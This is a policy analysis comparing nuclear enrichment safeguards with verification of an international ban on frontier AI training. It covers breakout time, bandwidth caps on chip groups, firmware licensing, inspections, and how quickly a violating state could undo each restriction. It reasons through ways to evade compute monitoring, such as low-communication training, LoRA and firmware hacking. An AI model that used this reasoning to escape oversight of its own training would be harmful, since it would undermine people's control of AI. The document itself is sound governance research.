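The enrichment industry is more concentrated than AI computing and grows far more slowly. Four companies had nearly all enrichment capacity in 2022, and the World Nuclear Association expects capacity to grow only 12% between 2025 and 2030. AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in one year, so an inspector's list of chips would go out of date much sooner than a list of enrichment equipment.

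In the nuclear case, an enrichment plant's location matters more than its size. An undated table by the WISE Uranium Project lists Natanz at 11,500 SWU a year and a French plant at Tricastin at 7.5 million. Natanz could supply less than a tenth of one large reactor's fuel, but starting from natural uranium, it could do enough enrichment for two bombs a year. France already has nuclear weapons, so few people worry that Tricastin will be used to make them. In AI, the largest computing fleets belong to companies in the United States, one of the countries a ban would most need to restrain.

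Large data centers are much easier to find than centrifuge plants. Physics Today gives a typical centrifuge plant's power use as 160 watts per square meter, about the same as a food-service building. Older enrichment plants, which forced uranium gas through porous barriers, used over 60 times as much power for the same floor area. The gas in a centrifuge plant is mostly below atmospheric pressure, so little leaks out, and the traces are undetectable more than a few kilometers away.

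Modern centrifuges typically use 50 to 60 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so enriching natural uranium for one bomb over a year would take about 30 kilowatts, roughly what 20 H100s draw. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP over a year would take some 9,200 H100s and 13 megawatts, which is harder to hide. But 10²⁴ FLOP over the same year would take only 92 H100s and about 130 kilowatts, so training near the draft agreement's threshold would be no easier to detect than enrichment.

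### The dispute over the analogy

People who find the comparison useful usually point first to how few countries have built nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, although many more countries have the skills and industry to build a bomb. Inspectors have also gained access to a great many sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency applied its safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

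That reach has limits. Of those states, 137 had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material.

Negotiators of the Iranian agreement chose a target for breakout time, calculated which combination of centrifuges and enriched uranium would meet it, and arranged for inspectors to check compliance. Iran kept the equipment and continued to use it under these limits. Supporters of AI agreements can say the same calculation is possible for chips, though with wider error margins. Inspectors were still confirming that Iran was within its main limits when the United States left the agreement, so its collapse doesn't refute this argument.

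Critics reply that the nuclear system restricted powerful countries much less than a ban on frontier AI training would. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and required other members to forgo them. Those five had an obvious interest in keeping newcomers out. A training ban would have to restrain the leaders in AI, including governments that might expect a lasting advantage from being first.

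Critics also point out that nuclear weapons have no consumer market. A state can give up weapons-grade uranium and still have cheap electricity, while a better AI model might be worth billions of dollars to the company that trains it. Many private firms, as well as governments, therefore have a reason to cheat or to lobby against the rules. Supporters can answer that an illegal model would be difficult to sell openly, but a state or company could still use it in secret.

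The nuclear record may also be too low a standard for AI. Four countries outside the original five now have nuclear weapons, though the nine have so far avoided nuclear war with one another. If a single superintelligent system could cause a global catastrophe, as Scher and colleagues fear, an AI agreement with the same record would have failed. This objection is weaker if the aim is to slow several competitors down or give them warning of one another's progress.

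Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes a position between the two camps and calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers ways to think about what inspectors can observe and how much uncertainty governments will accept, but it doesn't show that AI rivals share an interest in restraint. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs but remain free to carry them out.

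Secrecy makes even that agreement difficult. Inspectors who examine a cluster to rule out a forbidden run could learn how a company trains its models or which sites do intelligence work. Some weapons are easier than others to separate from legitimate industry. A missile silo has one purpose, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places computing clusters between these cases because they are large and visible but do many kinds of permitted work. Better analysis of monitoring data would catch more violations but reveal more secrets, which could make governments less willing to provide the data.

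Enrichment plants hold commercial secrets too, and inspectors have found ways to do their work without exposing them, such as monitoring the pipes outside the centrifuge halls. The gas in those pipes reveals what the plant is producing but not how the centrifuges work. Researchers have yet to show that they can separate what a training cluster is doing from how it works as well as this when the cluster is owned by a hostile state.

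Late detection also has different consequences in the two cases. If inspectors discover missing uranium after two months, the violator may still have to make the metal and assemble the bomb, and other states may be able to find and seize the material. Daley argues that if inspectors discover a training run only after its owner has copied the finished model, they learn what happened too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

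## Proposed rules for lengthening breakout time

A warning is more useful if the violator still has a lot of work to do when others receive it. Several proposals would therefore slow the conversion of serving fleets to training, rather than rely only on catching a training run in progress. Rules can impose restrictions that slow a run while they are in place and that take a long time to remove.

### Monitored sites and switched-off chips

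The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips above the registration limit and bring it into a declared site. Large data centers could stay where they are and keep their private owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Any later transfer would need 14 days' notice and approval from the agreement's technical body.

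Consolidation is meant to make chips easier to monitor and, if necessary, to disable. It wouldn't slow training at the example site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would become one of the declared sites. It could even help a state that openly breaks the agreement, because chips that had been too scattered for a large training run would share a building with enough power and cooling for one. Limits on the links inside each site would then matter more.

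The draft requires sites to be open to physical inspection, and gives the example of inspectors being able to reach each site within 12 hours from an international airport. The example site can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in eight hours, so the draft's provision for continuous on-site monitoring is more important than how quickly inspectors can travel there.

If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. This measure disrupts lawful services the most, since customers lose everything the site provides. It is also fairly easy to undo because the chips, cables and cooling stay in place. An owner who expelled the inspectors would only have to restore power, test the links and replace faulty parts, which would take between two days and two weeks by the earlier assumptions for testing and ramping up.

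Licensing could make a shutdown last longer. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes chips that stop working unless they have an up-to-date license from a regulator. Existing chips with certain common security features could support this within a year through an update to their firmware (the built-in software that controls them).

If each license lasted a week and a state expelled the inspectors just after a renewal, the example site could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP before its chips stopped. That is 20 times the draft agreement's limit for a training run, but a fifth of a 10²⁶ run. The state could do more if it hacked the firmware, and Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote controls.

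The draft also allows its governing council, led by the United States and China, to disable chips remotely. Few governments would want a rival to be able to shut down their data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any remote shutdown.

### Groups of chips that nobody can join

Kulp and colleagues proposed a less drastic restriction, the "Fixed Set", in 2024. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to connect to other chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists selling chips in fixed sets as a possible way to enforce export rules.

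Scher and Thiergart used Llama 3.1-405B on groups of 128 H100s to calculate how slow the link out of each group would have to be to hinder training. Serving text takes about 85 kilobytes a second. For training, they assume a violator who exchanges updates 100 times less often than usual and makes each update 100 times smaller. Each group would then send 8.12 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggest a cap of 125 kilobytes a second, which is enough for serving but only about a hundredth of what this kind of training needs.

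Under that rule, the example site would consist of about 780 groups. A single group would need nearly nine months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If all the groups trained one model together, every ten minutes of training would be followed by an exchange lasting 18 hours. The site would then reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 35 days instead of eight hours, and 10²⁶ FLOP in more than nine years instead of 33 days.

These delays depend on how long the groups can train without exchanging updates. If they could exchange updates every 500 steps instead of every 100, the first run would take one week and the second about two years. But averaging 780 diverging copies would waste much of the computation.

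A violator could also divide the model's layers among the groups, but intermediate results would then have to cross the capped links. Scher and Thiergart calculate a training speed of 12.5 tokens a second for an example with 128 groups. Even if compression and other improvements made training 100 times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

The cap would also cause problems for lawful services. Loading Llama's weights through it would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose opening the link fully at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, image generation had bursts nearly six times the cap. Operators might have to run image and video services on separate, more closely supervised groups.

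Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a cap of one gigabit per second for each rack of 72 GB200s. That is a thousand times the limit Scher and Thiergart suggest, and it leaves room for images and other bulky data. The design also includes a router that sends each request to a random rack. If a violator divided a model's layers among racks, most intermediate results would arrive at racks that held the wrong layers.

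Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of current frontier models would take at least 350 times as long under these restrictions. The estimate is weak evidence because an AI model produced it and the company has not yet built the system or tested it against attackers.

The design does much less to stop training of a model that fits in one rack, because every rack then needs the same averaged update and random delivery hardly matters. In the earlier example with DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model, each rack has to exchange 336 gigabytes after every 17 minutes of training, which takes 45 minutes at one gigabit a second. If the racks keep training during the exchange, the run takes less than three times as long as it would without the cap. The example site would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under a day and 10²⁶ in about three months. These estimates ignore the losses from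 averaging many copies.

Lucid Computing acknowledges that its design isn't aimed at models small enough for one rack, but claims that the cap and router would stop several racks from training such a model efficiently. The calculation above suggests that low-communication training could get around the cap and router.

Random routing also makes serving less efficient. A rack that receives the next message in a conversation usually won't have the cache from earlier messages, so it has to process the whole conversation again. The extra computation would be especially large for agents, which make many requests with a growing history. Their web searches and code would also have to run outside the racks. Lucid Computing expects most text services to need only modest changes, but says fine-tuning and research would be disrupted more.

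### Weaker chips and smaller fleets

A rule could require inference-only chips, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing and testing suitable ones would take at least two years, plus time for mass production. They warn that it may be impossible to make a chip that a skilled state couldn't use for training. Some current inference chips lack operations that the backward pass needs, but a state might run those operations on other chips or approximate them. Inference-only chips could still be useful for domestic regulation, because firms have fewer resources than states and more reason to fear whistleblowers.

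If the example site switched to chips that couldn't train models, it couldn't be converted to training without replacing those chips. The operator would have to retire working hardware, and someone would have to decide what to do with the old chips. If they were stored in a nearby warehouse, a violator could bring them back. A team of 100 technicians, each installing four eight-chip servers per day, would need about a month to reinstall them.

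A cap on how many chips each owner may hold would divide control of the chips while leaving them in use. With a limit of 10,000, a single firm would need 11 months for the 10²⁶ run and just over three days for 10²⁴. Large AI services could still operate, though with more difficulty, by renting chips from several owners. The cap would restrain a state much less, because a state could order ten firms to pool their chips. Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in less than four weeks, so splitting ownership might add about a month to the changeover.

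Limits on existing chips also achieve little if a country can quickly get new ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 100,000 H100-equivalents about every five days. The draft agreement would therefore track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and its council could limit yearly production. The limit would allow replacements and modest growth but not a stockpile.

### Choosing the breakout time first

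The negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran started from a target for breakout time and worked back to limits on equipment and material. A proposal published in September 2026 would do the same for AI. It would require that even a skilled, well-funded violator need at least two to three years to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones, defined as models that can improve AI without human help or enable a biological weapons attack.

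Regulators could allow a stronger model if owners had fewer chips, or more chips if the permitted models were weaker. If a better training method leaked, they would tighten the limits. The proposal also suggests destroying the weights of some of the strongest existing models, including GPT-6, so that violators would have to start from a weaker model.

The three-year target is meant to leave room for error. If regulators overestimate breakout time by a factor of three, others may still have one year to respond. With a one-year target, the same error would leave only four months.

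A two-year breakout time is a demanding target. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model took 10²⁷ FLOP. For the run to last at least two years at 35% utilization, a country could have no more than about 46,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply that the United States had about 11.5 million running at the end of 2025. If one job could use them all, the run would take less than three days.

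If a country kept most of its serving fleet, almost all of the two-year breakout time would therefore have to come from something other than the speed of its chips. Fixed Sets and the research needed to work out what to train might each provide much of it. But regulators would have to estimate both, and they have no equivalent of separative work for converting FLOP into danger. If they underestimated what a violator could do with a permitted model, the official breakout time could be wrong by years.

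### How quickly a violator could undo each measure

The next table estimates how long it would take to remove each restriction at the example site after the operator had expelled the inspectors.

| Measure | What the violator has to do | Time to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth cap in software | Change settings or replace a program | Hours |
| Chips switched off | Restore power and test the cluster | 2 days to 2 weeks |
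| Unplugged cables | Reconnect and test them | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Expired licenses | Break the firmware | Unknown |
| Removed switches | Find, install and test new ones | Weeks to months |
| Chips stored abroad | Recover them or get new ones | Months or longer |
| Inference-only chips | Replace them | Months or longer |

The estimate for cables is based on 50 technicians each reconnecting 300 a day, which would restore 100,000 links in about a week. Testing could take another week. Scher and Thiergart note that unplugging cables would limit bandwidth but may not be a good long-term solution.

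Removing switches would take longer to undo, though perhaps not as long as it seems, because a violator wouldn't have to rebuild the original network. The site would need roughly 600 to 1,000 switches if each server used a single port, as in the cheaper refit described earlier. Ordinary data centers use similar equipment, which a state could requisition within weeks. A firm acting alone would have to buy the switches, and a large order might attract attention.

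Storing chips abroad is more reliable because the violator can't get them back without another government's help. Both sides would have to trust the host government, and customers at home would lose access to the chips. Storage abroad is therefore better suited to surplus hardware, such as research clusters left idle by a training ban, than to chips that run existing services.

Several of the cheapest measures are also among the quickest to undo, but they can still be worthwhile. Two weeks spent reconnecting cables would add over 40% to the 33-day run, and would make up nearly all the breakout time for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

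### Noticing the changeover sooner

The verification plans published in 2025 are mostly meant to give others earlier warning of a changeover, not to make it take longer. Baker and colleagues describe six layers: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

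Of the technical layers, chip features could reveal the most about what a chip is doing, but inspectors may not trust the supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips. Network devices and sensors could be added to existing machines, though some would require redesigning the equipment around the chips.

These plans focus on thousands of chips working for several months. The 10²⁴ run at the example site might fall below that scale, since it uses about as much chip time as 1,100 chips working for one month. An agreement with a threshold this low would need finer monitoring than Baker and colleagues set out to design.

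Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School suggest "digital perimeters" around clusters. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), these perimeters commit to a cluster's traffic, which means creating a record that the operator can't later alter undetected. The record could help inspectors prove what happened, but it wouldn't slow an operator who no longer cared about being caught.

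### Reinforcement learning and better algorithms

Critics can object that all these restrictions target ordinary pre-training. Scher and Thiergart concede that bandwidth caps could lose much of their effect if most training computation went into generating data rather than updating weights. Reinforcement learning already works this way when rollouts take up most of the chip time.

A tight bandwidth cap would still hinder reinforcement learning, because the groups producing rollouts need new weights. At 125 kilobytes a second, an 8-bit copy of the 671-billion-weight model would take two months to reach a group. At Lucid Computing's gigabit a second, it would take 90 minutes, which may be fast enough.

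A violator could avoid sending the whole model by using LoRA, which trains only a small number of weights. If those weights made up 0.1% of the model, sending them would take 90 minutes even under the tighter cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list both LoRA and reinforcement learning among the cases that researchers still have to test.

Supporters of the caps reply that inspectors can tighten them as training methods improve. Tighter caps work only while serving models needs less bandwidth than the new kinds of training. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into distributed training methods that would help violators work outside monitored sites.

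Better algorithms would shorten breakout time even if every chip stayed in its group. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly improvement. At that rate, a single 128-chip group could match today's nine-month run in about three months after a year of progress, and in about ten days after three years. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

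They propose banning research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without a ban, limits on chips would have to reach ordinary home computers. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. However, it would be much harder to verify than a chip count, since useful ideas can come from small experiments.

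### Secrets and hidden chips

Inspections can also expose secrets, as Daley warns. A shorter draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let an international agency rerun declared work at its own facility, for which it might need the model's weights and customer data. Scher and Thiergart discuss giving inspectors temporary access to code, and suggest that those inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with their home country.

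Some restrictions, such as a bandwidth cap, reveal fewer secrets. A cap can work on encrypted traffic because enforcing it only requires measuring how much data passes. But an inspector who sees only the volume can't tell an answer sent to a customer from a rollout generated for training. Methods that protect more secrets therefore tend to leave more doubt about how an operator is using the chips.

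Military data centers make this trade-off harder. The draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different treatment could undermine the agreement if countries thought it unfair. The reduced access would also give a state an obvious place to hide a forbidden run.

Undeclared sites escape these limits. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites with 1,000, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 33 days. They propose surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. They expect tracking new chips to be easier because so few companies make the essential parts. ASML, for example, makes all the most advanced machines for printing chip circuits. But tracking production would not locate chips that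 disappeared before the agreement began.

### Responding after inspectors leave

Any state can expel inspectors, and a longer breakout time only helps if other countries use it to respond. Sanctions might persuade a government to stop, but they may take longer to work than a 33-day training run. Disabling a data center could be much faster but could also start a war. States would have to agree on their response beforehand to make good use of a few weeks' warning.

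Destroying chips and the factories that make them would make breakout take far longer. Scher and colleagues considered this but decided that the extra time wasn't clearly worth the loss of existing AI services. Their choice depends on governments being willing to act quickly. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other would have to confront a nuclear-armed rival within weeks. This is a weak point in any plan that keeps large fleets of chips running.

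### How soon the rules could be ready

Estimates of preparation time range from weeks to years, mainly because the proposals assume different adversaries. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say engineers could install software limits in a couple of person-weeks, but an operator could easily falsify the readings. Scher and Thiergart rate bandwidth limits as highly feasible within two years, including new hardware that inspectors can check. They estimate one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing machines, and two to five years for new chips with stronger security to make up most of the stock.

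Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but say the political will doesn't exist. Because secure remote controls aren't ready, they would begin with inspectors on site or the chips switched off. Baker and colleagues are also optimistic about the long run. They found a plausible way around every technical obstacle they identified, but they don't consider the technical layers reliable yet.

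Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, is more skeptical about the current evidence. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that engineers have largely not examined the ones that policy proposals rely on. Lucid Computing plans to build a prototype of its design and invite attacks on it at a partner's cluster.
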